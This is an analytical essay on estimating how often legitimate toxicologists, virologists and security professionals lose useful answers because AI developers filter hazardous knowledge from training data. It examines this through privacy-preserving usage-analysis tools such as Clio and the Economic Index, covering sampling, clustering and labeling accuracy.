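# Using Privacy-Protected AI Usage Data to Estimate Professional Demand for Dual-Use Knowledge

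## What is being counted, and why it matters

Dual-use knowledge can be used both for protective or scientific work and for deliberate harm. Examples include how a toxin acts or how an exploit (code that abuses a software flaw) works. Developers of AI models restrict this knowledge because a chatbot cannot easily tell whether a user intends harm. The restrictions also affect toxicologists, virologists and security staff, who need the material for ordinary work. Developers keep logs of what people ask, and some can analyze those logs in aggregate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool at the developer Anthropic that reports groups of similar conversations without any person reading them. A developer could therefore, in principle, estimate how often legitimate professionals ask for dual-use knowledge that the model never learned. No published study appears to report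 that number.

The number would count knowledge gaps. Suppose a toxicologist at a poison center takes a call about a suspected nerve-agent exposure and asks a model how the agent acts. The textbook answer is that it disables acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down the messenger chemical acetylcholine, so muscles and glands keep receiving signals they should not. Atropine helps because it blocks some of acetylcholine's receptors. The model might instead reply that the agent itself blocks those receptors. That reply would be fluent and use the right vocabulary, but it would make atropine look like the wrong drug. Or the model might give a few sentences on the dangers of chemicals and nothing on mechanism. Either reply would count as a knowledge gap if the model gave it because it lacked the knowledge.

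### Three ways to fail the same user

A knowledge gap can come from hazard filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns their content. But the model might instead have refused to answer the toxicologist, or a safety classifier may have stopped the exchange. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests and answers in restricted areas. Some developers add a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for virology and toxicology questions.

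The toxicologist may get no usable answer in any of these cases, but the fixes differ. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, so a developer can relax them for a user whose profession it has checked. The developer can't relax a filter this way after training. It has to train another model, train the existing one further on the missing documents, or supply the information from outside when the question comes in. A count that combines all these failures is therefore no use for deciding about filtering, because a looser classifier might fix most of them.

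### What filtering removes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the method. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biological-threat topics, then searched the training data for those terms. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms. The milder one used a small classifier to score such documents during the last stage of training, and removed only those above a threshold. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the last. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of threat-related biology, and showed no apparent loss of performance outside biology.

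Those results come from a sensible way to test a safeguard, but they either count a virologist's loss as the safeguard's success or leave it out. The threat-related test, on which a low score meant success, includes a question about which viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is an ordinary question for a gene-therapy researcher. The team also left virology and medical genomics out of its test of benign biology because those topics overlap too much with the filtered ones.

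*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, or a third. None of the harmless tests, which included general chemistry and biology, showed a significant drop. The team scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a cutoff, and these results hold for only one cutoff. Filtering too aggressively hurt performance mainly in chemistry and biology, so the developer has to decide where to set the cutoff.

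Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the best picture of what a heavy loss looks like to a user. They filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. With token filtering, free-response answers to common health questions were correct roughly a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were coherent but false, such as one that named cancer and heart disease as causes of dry lips. Performance fell slightly in biology, which borders on medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

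These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the trend with size matters more than any single score. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues removed virology, cybersecurity and other subjects, and found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. It is not yet known whether this holds for frontier models, and Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

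The loss can also vary widely within a single subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The largest models' rank correlation with laboratory measurements of mutation effects fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. These models are not chatbots, and the test is narrow, but if a chatbot's losses were as uneven, an average for "virology" would not accurately describe the loss to either an HIV laboratory or an influenza laboratory.

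It is hard to tell how much developers filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data for deployed chatbots. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering widely used in production models, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes frontier developers as increasingly adopting it. OpenAI states that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. For Claude Opus 5, the training data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" but names no hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues complained that no developer gives precise details of what it filtered, how much, or how it judged the result. One of them, Stella Biderman, said in Fortune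 (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive". These details matter for the count because if a developer removed nothing hazardous from a model's training data, none of the failures in that model's logs can be attributed to filtering.

### The quantity

Let N be the number of conversations in some period. The number of professional conversations that fail because of filtering is then

D = N × p × q × g

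where

- p is the share of conversations in the dual-use domain,
- q is the share of those that come from legitimate professionals,
- g is the share of those professional conversations that hit a knowledge gap which filtering caused.

The formula holds only if each share is conditional on the one before it. Suppose an analyst measures g across everyone who asks about toxins, including students, because professionals are hard to identify. Students ask easier questions, which the filtered model may still answer correctly. If the analyst finds a rate of 4% when the true rate among professionals is 10%, the estimate of D will be 40% of its true value, and the analyst won't be able to detect the error from the calculation alone.

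The words "which filtering caused" matter in the definition of g because models get things wrong for many reasons. For example, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A wrong answer about a toxin should count toward g only if an otherwise identical model, trained on the unfiltered data, would have answered correctly. The researchers in the experiments above could make that comparison because they trained models in pairs, but a developer with one production model usually has no second model to compare it with.

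g depends on the product around the model as well as on the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of threat-related questions. So a filtered model with web search may answer the toxicologist correctly when the same model without search would fail. Refusals also affect the count. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, and the version with the medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. In a log, these would look like ordinary refusals, although the model had little knowledge to withhold. The definition used here does not count refusals as knowledge gaps, so D will understate the knowledge lost wherever a developer both filters and trains for refusal.

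The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer logs 10 million conversations in a month, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, concern the domain. If professionals account for 30% of those, or 3,000, and 10% of the 3,000 encounter a gap, then D is 300.

The figure of 300 is uncertain because the developer counts only N directly and estimates the three shares. Suppose each share could be half or double its stated value. If all three err in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so D could be as high as 2,400 or as low as about 38. Independent errors would partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale they combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so three factors of two make a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, and the range narrows to roughly 90 to 1,000. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though. If one automated labeler assigns both topic and profession,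 and technical vocabulary influences both labels, then p and q will be too high together.

### Three hundred out of what?

The same count of 300 can look negligible or alarming. The last row of the table assumes that the 3,000 professional conversations come from 600 people and that the gaps affect 150 of them.

| Denominator | Size | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 0.003% |
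| Conversations in the domain | 10,000 | 3% |
| Professionals' conversations in the domain | 3,000 | 10% |
| Professionals who asked | 600 | 25% |

A developer defending its filter will want to cite the top row, and a professional society the bottom one. Both figures are true, but the rate per conversation is a poor guide to how much filtering hinders professionals. It halves if the product attracts another 10 million conversations about recipes and homework, even though nothing changes for the toxicologist. Student questions dilute the rate per domain query in the same way, but to a lesser degree. The rate among professionals' own conversations is g, which should respond most directly when a developer tightens or loosens a filter.

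The rate per professional measures the share of people the filter affects, so it depends on how the gaps are spread among them. If the 300 gaps fell on 30 heavy users instead of 150 people, the share would drop from 25% to 5% with D unchanged. Calculating the rate also requires counting people, which is harder than counting conversations.

Whichever denominator a study picks, it has to state whose conversations are in N. The published Clio results exclude business and API customers, as Tamkin and colleagues note, so a hospital or security firm with that kind of account would be missing from the numerator and denominator of every fraction. Counting conversations can also misstate need, since one user who rephrases the same question in five new chats can produce five gaps, while a colleague who never asks because they have heard the model is useless on toxins produces none.

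### Occurrences are not harms

D gives every gap the same weight. Suppose that in 299 of the 300 conversations the user turns to a reference book and loses ten minutes, about 50 hours in all, and that in the remaining one the gap delays an antidote. The average harm per gap describes neither kind of case. The harm from a gap depends on what was at stake, whether another source was available, and whether the user noticed the gap. A user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a user who gets a confident false answer may not. One knowledge gap could therefore do more damage than many refusals, and a developer that compared the two by frequency alone would get the comparison wrong.

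### Whether the number is worth having

Estimating D matters because developers now make filtering decisions after measuring the benefits but not the drawbacks. To judge the benefits, they have scores on threat-related tests and, for open-weight models, how much training it takes to restore the removed knowledge. To judge the drawbacks, they have mostly exam questions in neighboring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that removing so much data may change a model's behavior in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks miss. Benchmarks also measure only how well a model answers a question, not how often people ask it. A developer choosing a cutoff of the kind Chen and colleagues describe needs to know both.

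An estimate would also help in deciding how much to invest in remedies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to databases of the missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues propose storing it in modules that a developer switches on for trusted deployments. Both cost money to build, so it matters whether demand is 300 conversations a month or 30,000. Even a very rough estimate of D would be enough to distinguish the two, because an eightfold error could raise 300 to at most 2,400 and lower 30,000 to no less than 3,750.

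The case against relying on D is that the most important needs may be too rare to appear in the logs. If an emergency arises once a year on average, a given month of logs has about a 92% chance of containing no instance of it, and a careless reader will take the zero as proof that nobody needs the knowledge. Developers justify filters on weapons knowledge because one success could be catastrophic, however few people ask about weapons. An assessment that counts rare disasters from misuse should also count rare emergencies in which professionals need the knowledge.

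This objection is stronger against a small D than a large one. When D is small, the loss to professionals could be trivial or grave, so a small D doesn't justify more filtering on its own. A large D is harder to dismiss because, at ten minutes each, 30,000 gaps a month add up to 5,000 hours of professional time, not counting emergencies.

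## How analysis tools turn conversations into counts

A developer can count its conversations directly, but it needs software that labels each one to find the share that concern dual-use knowledge (p in the formula for D). Anthropic has published the prompts, most of the settings and some error rates for its analysis tool Clio, which Anthropic (2026) now calls Anthropic Insights, so an outsider can follow how it processes a single conversation.

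### One question, step by step

The poison-center toxicologist mentioned earlier might write, "Suspected nerve-agent exposure. How do these agents act, and why doesn't atropine restore muscle strength?" This message and the labels below are invented, but the steps are the ones Tamkin and colleagues describe.

Clio starts from a random sample. To get an overview of how people use Claude, the team sampled a million conversations from eight days in October 2024. A developer that logs 10 million chats a month and samples 100,000 has a 1% chance of including the toxicologist's chat. If 0.1% of chats concern the domain, the sample will contain about 100 of them, usually between 80 and 120. But it will contain only about three of the 300 professional gaps in the earlier invented example, and that count will often be as low as one or as high as five by chance.

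A small model then reads each sampled conversation and answers questions about it, and each answer is called a facet. For the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", the model writes at most two sentences and leaves out all proper nouns, including names and places. The toxicologist's chat might become "to explain how nerve agents affect the body and why atropine does not restore muscle strength." The summary doesn't show that the user works at a poison center, that a patient was waiting, or whether the answer was right. An analyst who wants those facts has to add a facet for each. Omitting proper nouns may also obscure the subject, since a pesticide's trade name is a proper noun and may be the only clue to its chemistry.

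Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents it as a point near those of texts with similar meanings. A standard procedure, k-means, then sorts these points into k clusters. It chooses k starting centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic does not disclose k, because the number would help abusers work out how many coordinated chats they could run without forming a cluster of their own.

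A larger model receives 50 summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, then writes a short description and a name that fits the first set but not the second. The toxicologist's cluster might be "Explain how poisons and overdoses affect the body." Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, gives 50 chats as an example minimum.

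The last step builds a hierarchy, because a run can produce thousands of clusters. Clio groups the cluster names into neighborhoods of about 40, and a model proposes broader headings for each neighborhood. The model then merges duplicate headings, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting one, and renames the headings to match their contents. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. The poison cluster might go under "Explain medical and pharmacological concepts" and then under "Provide health information." Neither heading indicates dual-use content. The base cluster comes closest to a count of the domain, but it combines conversations about nerve agents with those about paracetamol overdoses.

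This analysis is inexpensive. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45.00 to read and summarize them. At those 2024 prices, analyzing all 10 million chats in the invented month would cost about $4,900. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, so longer conversations would cost more.

### Why clusters undercount rare topics

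Clio works bottom-up, meaning nobody lists the topics in advance. Tamkin and colleagues designed it this way to find uses and abuses that Anthropic had not thought to look for. Its clusters are poorly suited to a study of dual-use knowledge, where the topic is already chosen and the aim is to measure how common it is.

Part of the reason lies in k-means itself. The procedure looks for centers that make this sum small:

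Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for conversation i and μᵢ is the center nearest to it. Adding a center for a group of n chats whose average lies at distance δ from the center of the large cluster containing them lowers the sum by about nδ². Using that center instead to split a popular topic of M chats into two halves, each centered a distance ε from the old center, lowers the sum by Mε². With 100 chats in the small group and 10,000 in the popular topic, the small group gets its own cluster only if δ is more than ten times ε. A popular topic such as web programming is therefore likely to be subdivided again before a rare one such as nerve agents gets its own cluster.

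The domain's chats may not lie close together. The sample in the cost estimate above has 100 of them, enough to fill one cluster of average size. But the toxicologist's question will probably be grouped with medical topics, a student's question about the same enzyme with homework, and a novelist's poisoning scene with fiction. Each would be a small part of a cluster about something else, so no cluster's size would show the total number of domain chats.

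Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) similarly warns outside researchers that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that differences in wording can split one topic among several clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that fall below the minimum size, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If the toxicologist then asked for help with a shift schedule, the whole chat might count as scheduling.

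Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and that it cannot prove that a pattern is absent. If a run returns no cluster about nerve agents, that is therefore not evidence that toxicologists don't ask about them.

### Asking every conversation the same question

The top-down alternative is to write the question first and have a model answer it for every conversation in the sample. For the toxicologist's field, the question might be "Does this conversation ask how a toxic chemical harms the body, or how to detect or treat exposure to it?" The estimate of p is then the share of conversations that get a yes. This estimate doesn't depend on k or on how popular the neighboring topics are. The shift schedule no longer matters either, because a conversation can count as toxicology whatever else it contains. In its appendix,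 Anthropic recommends such fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for showing what each category contains.

The difficulty then lies in wording the question, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors from a badly phrased one are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying chats. In its 2026 pilot with three outside research groups, the company removed one group's entire facet because it suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. A question also needs a "none of these" answer. If the model is asked which hazardous subject a chat concerns and is given only hazardous subjects to choose from, it will pick one even for a chat about a recipe.

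One pilot study shows how much the wording of prompts can matter. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, designed 17 facets and applied them to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. They first tested each facet on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts that researchers may read. The model's initial answers matched the researchers' own labels 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the prompts until all the answers on those conversations matched.

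That is weak evidence of accuracy, especially for a rare topic. A labeler that is right 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten on about one facet in 18, even with new conversations, and the team had already used these to fix the prompts. Ten random chats would also have only a 1% chance of including any from a domain that makes up 0.1% of traffic. WildChat is also an awkward test set because it leans toward casual and creative use. Anthropic found that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

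Shao and colleagues also used normalized entropy to check that each facet spread conversations across its categories. The measure is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every conversation falls in the same one. Several of their main facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A yes/no question about a topic that appears in 0.1% of conversations would score about 0.01 even if every answer were correct, so a dual-use study that used this check would discard its best question. It would do better to test the question on conversations written for the purpose, half of them in the domain and half near misses, such as questions about food poisoning or houseplant toxicity.

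### Selecting first, then clustering

A top-down question misses conversations of a kind its author forgot to describe. For example, some organophosphate pesticides disable the same enzyme as nerve agents, but a question that mentions only weapons would miss a farm doctor who asks about the pesticides. Clustering can reveal such omissions, so it makes sense to use both methods.

Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections. A model answered yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election "at all (even if only loosely)." Clio then clustered the conversations marked yes, and staff reviewed the clusters. Some were benign, such as explanations of the US political system. Others led to further runs, limited manual review and the removal of accounts where staff found violations. Because this was a safety investigation, Anthropic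 could switch off the minimum cluster sizes, which a published study would have to keep.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied a fuller version of this method to something about as rare as the invented toxicology domain. They looked for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. An inexpensive model first screened 1.5 million conversations and set aside the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe, and Clio's clustering then grouped descriptions of what happened in them. The most common severe problem, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100.

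Selecting relevant chats before clustering gives a dual-use study finer detail. A random sample of 100,000 chats would contain only enough conversations from the domain to fill about one cluster. If the developer instead screens all 10 million chats and clusters the 10,000 that get a yes to the screening question, clusters of the same size would divide the domain into about 100 groups. That is enough to separate antidotes from pesticide safety and exam revision, and to find chats that the screening question should have excluded.

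The screening step also loses some relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that their screener kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of their measures, so roughly one in ten never reached the stronger model. They also set the screener to exclude users with malicious intent. A dual-use study that copied this rule would lose any toxicologist whose question looked malicious, even though the study is trying to count legitimate needs that look suspicious.

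Cluster names can be misleading even when the clusters are well selected. According to Anthropic's appendix, Clio's prompts slightly bias cluster names toward clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and the names tend to overstate how serious the typical conversation is. Ordinary legal guidance can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice." A cluster of clinicians asking about antidotes might be given a name about chemical weapons, and a reader who saw only the name would count them as a threat.

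### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in two ways in 2024. Reviewers checked Clio's individual steps on real conversations, half from ordinary traffic and half from chats that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The team also had a model write artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages, and measured how often Clio put them in the right broad category.

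| Test | Ordinary | Flagged or concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Summary accurate (200 real chats) | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster name accurate (183 clusters) | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial chat under the right heading | 94% of 19,476 | 84% of 19,488 |

The summaries were accurate in 96% of the 200 chats. Most errors occurred when a long conversation covered several topics and the summary left some out, usually keeping the more harmful ones. This would make a count of alarming questions about toxins more reliable than a count of mild ones. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. Because that figure covers only chats wrongly included in a cluster, it doesn't measure how many toxicology chats ended up in other clusters, which may be the larger error for a rare topic.

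The drop in accuracy from 94% to 84% is the result most relevant to dual-use subjects, because the concerning set included questions about illegal drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures. With more than 19,000 chats in each set, chance cannot explain the difference. Tamkin and colleagues attribute it partly to the model's evasiveness. A model that avoids describing a hazardous request plainly might summarize the toxicologist's chat as "a question about chemical safety," which would then be grouped with advice on cleaning products. They also think evasiveness made the artificial chats worse, and some of the concerning categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Reviewers found that summaries of real flagged chats were at least as accurate as those of ordinary chats, which suggests that poor test data and overlapping categories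 explain a good part of the drop.

Even so, the 84% can't serve as an error rate for toxicology. The team tested the two sets separately, so Clio had to distinguish concerning topics from each other, but not concerning questions from similar harmless ones. The second task is harder for dual-use knowledge, because a question about nerve agents may differ from one about ordinary pharmacology by a single word. The test categories were also common, each averaging about 5% of the test set, or 50 times the share in the toxicology example.

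A category's size affects the accuracy of its count because chats can be misfiled both into and out of it. Suppose the domain has 100 chats and the tool files 16 of them under other headings. A neighboring medical topic has 5,000 chats, and the tool misfiles 1% of those, or 50, into the domain. The tool would report 134 chats for the domain, an overcount of about a third, even though it placed 99% of the neighboring topic correctly. Such errors tend to cancel out among categories of similar size, but usually not between a rare topic and a large neighbor.

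Later evidence for the tool is piecemeal. The 2024 tests used Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no published test appears to have repeated the artificial-chat experiment with newer models. Anthropic's appendix, written in August 2026, still relies on the 3% figure from 2024. It adds that the published accuracy figures cover only facets about a conversation's topic, and that researchers should not cite them for facets that judge the model's behavior. That restriction does not affect p, but it rules out using the 94% figure for a label such as "the model lacked the knowledge."

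Individual studies have checked their own labels instead. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, that standard accepts a moderate case rated as severe, so it doesn't show that a count of severe cases is accurate. With a yes/no label, every answer would pass. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used a stricter check. The researchers compared a model's labels with automatic logs, and in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code, the logs showed that code had changed. Toxicology has no such log, so a dual-use study would need human experts to label test conversations.

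### Long chats, agent sessions and the unit of counting

A count also depends on how the tool draws its sample. For their overview of general use, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, so a chat with two replies and a chat with forty had the same chance of selection. For their comparison of languages, they sampled the model's replies at random, then kept only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, together with everything before it. If f is the fraction of replies in the sample, a conversation with m replies enters with probability

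1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

which is close to fm when f is small. The forty-reply chat is then about 20 times as likely to enter as the two-reply one.

Sampling by reply can change p considerably. Suppose toxicology chats average two replies because professionals ask one thing and leave, while other chats average ten. If the true share of toxicology chats is 0.1%, sampling by reply would give an estimate of about 0.02%. It could also overrepresent emergencies, since Shao and colleagues found that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for trivial ones. An analyst can correct the bias by weighting each sampled conversation by 1/m, where m is its number of replies, provided the log records m for the whole conversation.

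Sampling by reply also cuts conversations off at the sampled reply, and weighting doesn't fix this. If a chat has 20 replies and the nerve-agent question comes up only at the 18th, a randomly chosen reply falls at or after that point 3 times in 20. Otherwise, the text Clio analyzes doesn't include the question. For a study of rare questions, sampling whole conversations is better.

Counts also depend on when the conversations were sampled. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) switched from seven-day samples to daily sampling and found that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. A chemical spill in the news could cause a similar spike in toxicology questions, and a study that sampled only that week would badly overstate monthly demand.

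AI agents make the unit of counting uncertain. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or running code, and one instruction can set off dozens of them. The *Agentic coding* study found about four exchanges with the user in a typical Claude Code session, and around ten actions per user request. Suppose the toxicologist has an agent compile a summary of poisoning cases in a session of that size, and one request and three of the resulting actions concern nerve agents.

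| Unit of counting | Units in the session | Units in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Session, labeled by main purpose | 1 | 0 |
| Session, labeled for any dual-use content | 1 | 1 |
| User request | 4 | 1 |
| Action | 40 | 3 |

Anthropic's published studies have used more than one of these units. The *Agentic coding* study assigned each session to the single kind of work that best described it, so this session would probably count as data analysis, with no record of the nerve agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead labeled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably link those actions into sessions, and it notes that agents that take many steps are therefore overrepresented. A coding agent that edits files all night can add more to such a count than thousands of toxicologists who each ask one question.

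For D, a yes/no label for any dual-use content in the session is the best choice of the four. It catches a need that arises in the middle of a larger task, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent takes. But it treats a session with one gap the same as a session with five, and a model has to read the whole transcript to apply it. Anthropic's researchers caution that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard, so the label would be harder to check than one for a short chat. N has to use the same unit the analyst chooses for D, because multiplying the number of sessions by a share measured across actions would give a number with no clear meaning.

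## What published usage studies show about scientific and security work

Developers have run tools like Clio over millions of conversations and published the results, but none of the studies described here gives a usable figure for p in toxicology or virology. For security, there are figures for neighboring kinds of work. The samples are big enough: if 0.1% of chats concern toxicology, as in the invented example, a million conversations contain about 1,000 of them. The figures are missing because most of these studies aim to find out which jobs and tasks use AI, so they sort conversations by the kind of work involved rather than by subjects such as toxicology.

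Most published usage studies use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. O*NET also groups tasks into broad work activities that many occupations share, such as "Analyzing data or information", which applies to a virologist as much as to an accountant.

### ChatGPT messages, sorted by activity

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), the best-known study of this kind, describes the use of OpenAI's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. To learn what people used it for, the team classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. An automated classifier labeled one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages for context, so the resulting shares are of messages rather than conversations. The team checked the classifier's prompts against human labels on the WildChat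 dataset.

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from about 53% in June 2024 to 72% in June 2025. Work use grew over that year, but personal use grew faster. A professional subject could therefore have lost share even as the number of questions about it rose, as in the recipes-and-homework example of dilution.

The study's topic categories are broad. The closest to scientific and security work are "computer programming" and "health, fitness, beauty or self-care," so a question about nerve agents might be counted in the same category as one about skin care. The researchers also matched each work-related message to an O*NET work activity. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that 81% of those messages involved two kinds of activity, one of which was obtaining and interpreting information.

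Looking at one occupation at a time doesn't help either. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that educators' top use is "documenting/recording information," not teaching. That activity and "making decisions and solving problems" ranked near the top in almost every occupation. The finding is useful for understanding office work, but categories this general are unlikely to show whether toxicologists are asking about toxins.

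OpenAI also used O*NET in a separate report on whether workers use AI for tasks outside their usual jobs. That report covered eight occupation groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. None of these is a science, health or security group, although some security staff may count as engineers.

### Looking for toxicology in the Economic Index

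Anthropic's Economic Index is a better place to search because it matches Claude conversations to individual O*NET tasks, which are much narrower than activities, and because anyone can download the results. But its headline figures cover broad categories. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that computer and mathematical work had made up 37% to 40% of Claude.ai use across its reports, and that education had risen from 9% to 13%.

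The task-level results are far more detailed. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 tasks in conversations from November 2025. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations. If the other 76% were spread evenly over 3,000 tasks, each would have about 0.025%. A subject with 0.1% of traffic would be four times that size, so O*NET's task categories are small enough to isolate toxicology if any of them matched that subject.

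One can test this on Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), whose March 2025 release includes a plain list of tasks and their shares. The list doesn't give counts, but a reader can work them out. The shares are whole multiples of about 0.0001027%, which is what one conversation would amount to in a sample of about 974,000. These are some of the tasks closest to dual-use work, with their wording shortened:

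| O*NET task | Share of conversations | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze organic or inorganic compounds to determine properties, structure or reactions | 0.263% | 2,559 |
| Analyze and report computer network security breaches or attempted breaches | 0.052% | 511 |
| Analyze large molecular datasets, such as genomic sequences | 0.047% | 462 |
| Analyze and evaluate security operations to identify risks | 0.040% | 394 |
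| Interpret results of microbial tests, hormone assays, PCR and similar tests | 0.039% | 377 |
| Analyze what causes inherited traits, and devise methods for altering them | 0.003% | 30 |

None of these figures is a share for toxicology, virology or vulnerability research (the search for exploitable flaws in software). For example, the 2,559 conversations in the first row could include chemistry homework, drug development and the detection of nerve agents, which all involve analyzing compounds. The number about toxic compounds could be 51 (2%) or 512 (20%), and the list doesn't show which is closer.

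The security rows come closer, because investigating a network breach is always security work. But that task includes both summarizing a log for a manager and figuring out how the intruder's exploit worked, and only the second is likely to need knowledge that a filter would remove. The wording about "security operations" could also refer to an audit of either a company's servers or its security guards.

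Even these shares are unstable. In an earlier round of results included in the same release, evaluating security operations made up 0.140% of conversations, compared with 0.040% in the later round. The lower figure is based on nearly 400 conversations, so its sampling error is only about 5%, and chance can't explain a drop of more than two-thirds. Either people's use or the labeling changed within months, but the two lists alone don't show which. A study that used one of these figures for p could be off by a factor of three, even before considering subject matter.

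A task missing from the list is harder still to interpret. The smallest shares among the first couple of hundred entries correspond to 15 conversations, which suggests that Anthropic dropped anything rarer. For a developer with 10 million conversations a month, a cutoff at that share would hide any task with fewer than about 150 conversations a month. A task can also be absent for reasons unrelated to demand. For example, Anthropic had not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, although it agrees that a language model could speed up the work. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and human checks may slow adoption.

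The March 2025 release also has a file of clusters, which follow the content of requests more closely than O*NET does. Anthropic sorted these clusters by size into 100 buckets and replaced each cluster's share with its bucket's average. This protects users, but a reader who found a cluster about poisons would see only the average share for clusters of roughly that size.

Anthropic (2026) published newer data in two reports. The March report covers conversations from February 5 to 12, and the June report sorts conversations by output into more than 30 types. Explanations are the most common type, at 17% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The toxicologist's question would presumably be counted as an explanation, as would questions about mortgages and black holes. The occupation closest to toxicologist in the June report's main text is pharmacist.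 Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, so a study that measured use by tokens would barely detect this kind of professional.

Privacy rules probably don't explain the missing subjects. The copy of the February 2026 data published under the title *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* has separate rows for Andorra, with 74 sampled conversations, and gives the share in which the user was learning something as 27%. If Anthropic can publish figures on 74 conversations, it could probably publish one on a subject with 1,000. It might have other reasons not to, such as reluctance to advertise hazardous use, but nobody can publish a figure for something no classifier measured.

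### Why a list of tasks blurs dual-use work

O*NET describes the tasks workers perform, but whether their knowledge is dual-use depends on what they work with. A technician who grows a harmless yeast and one who grows the anthrax bacterium may follow many of the same steps. The O*NET task for both is to isolate and maintain cultures of "bacteria or other microorganisms." This description is sensible for a job, since the equipment and training overlap, but it doesn't specify the organism, which a developer would use to decide whether a document is hazardous.

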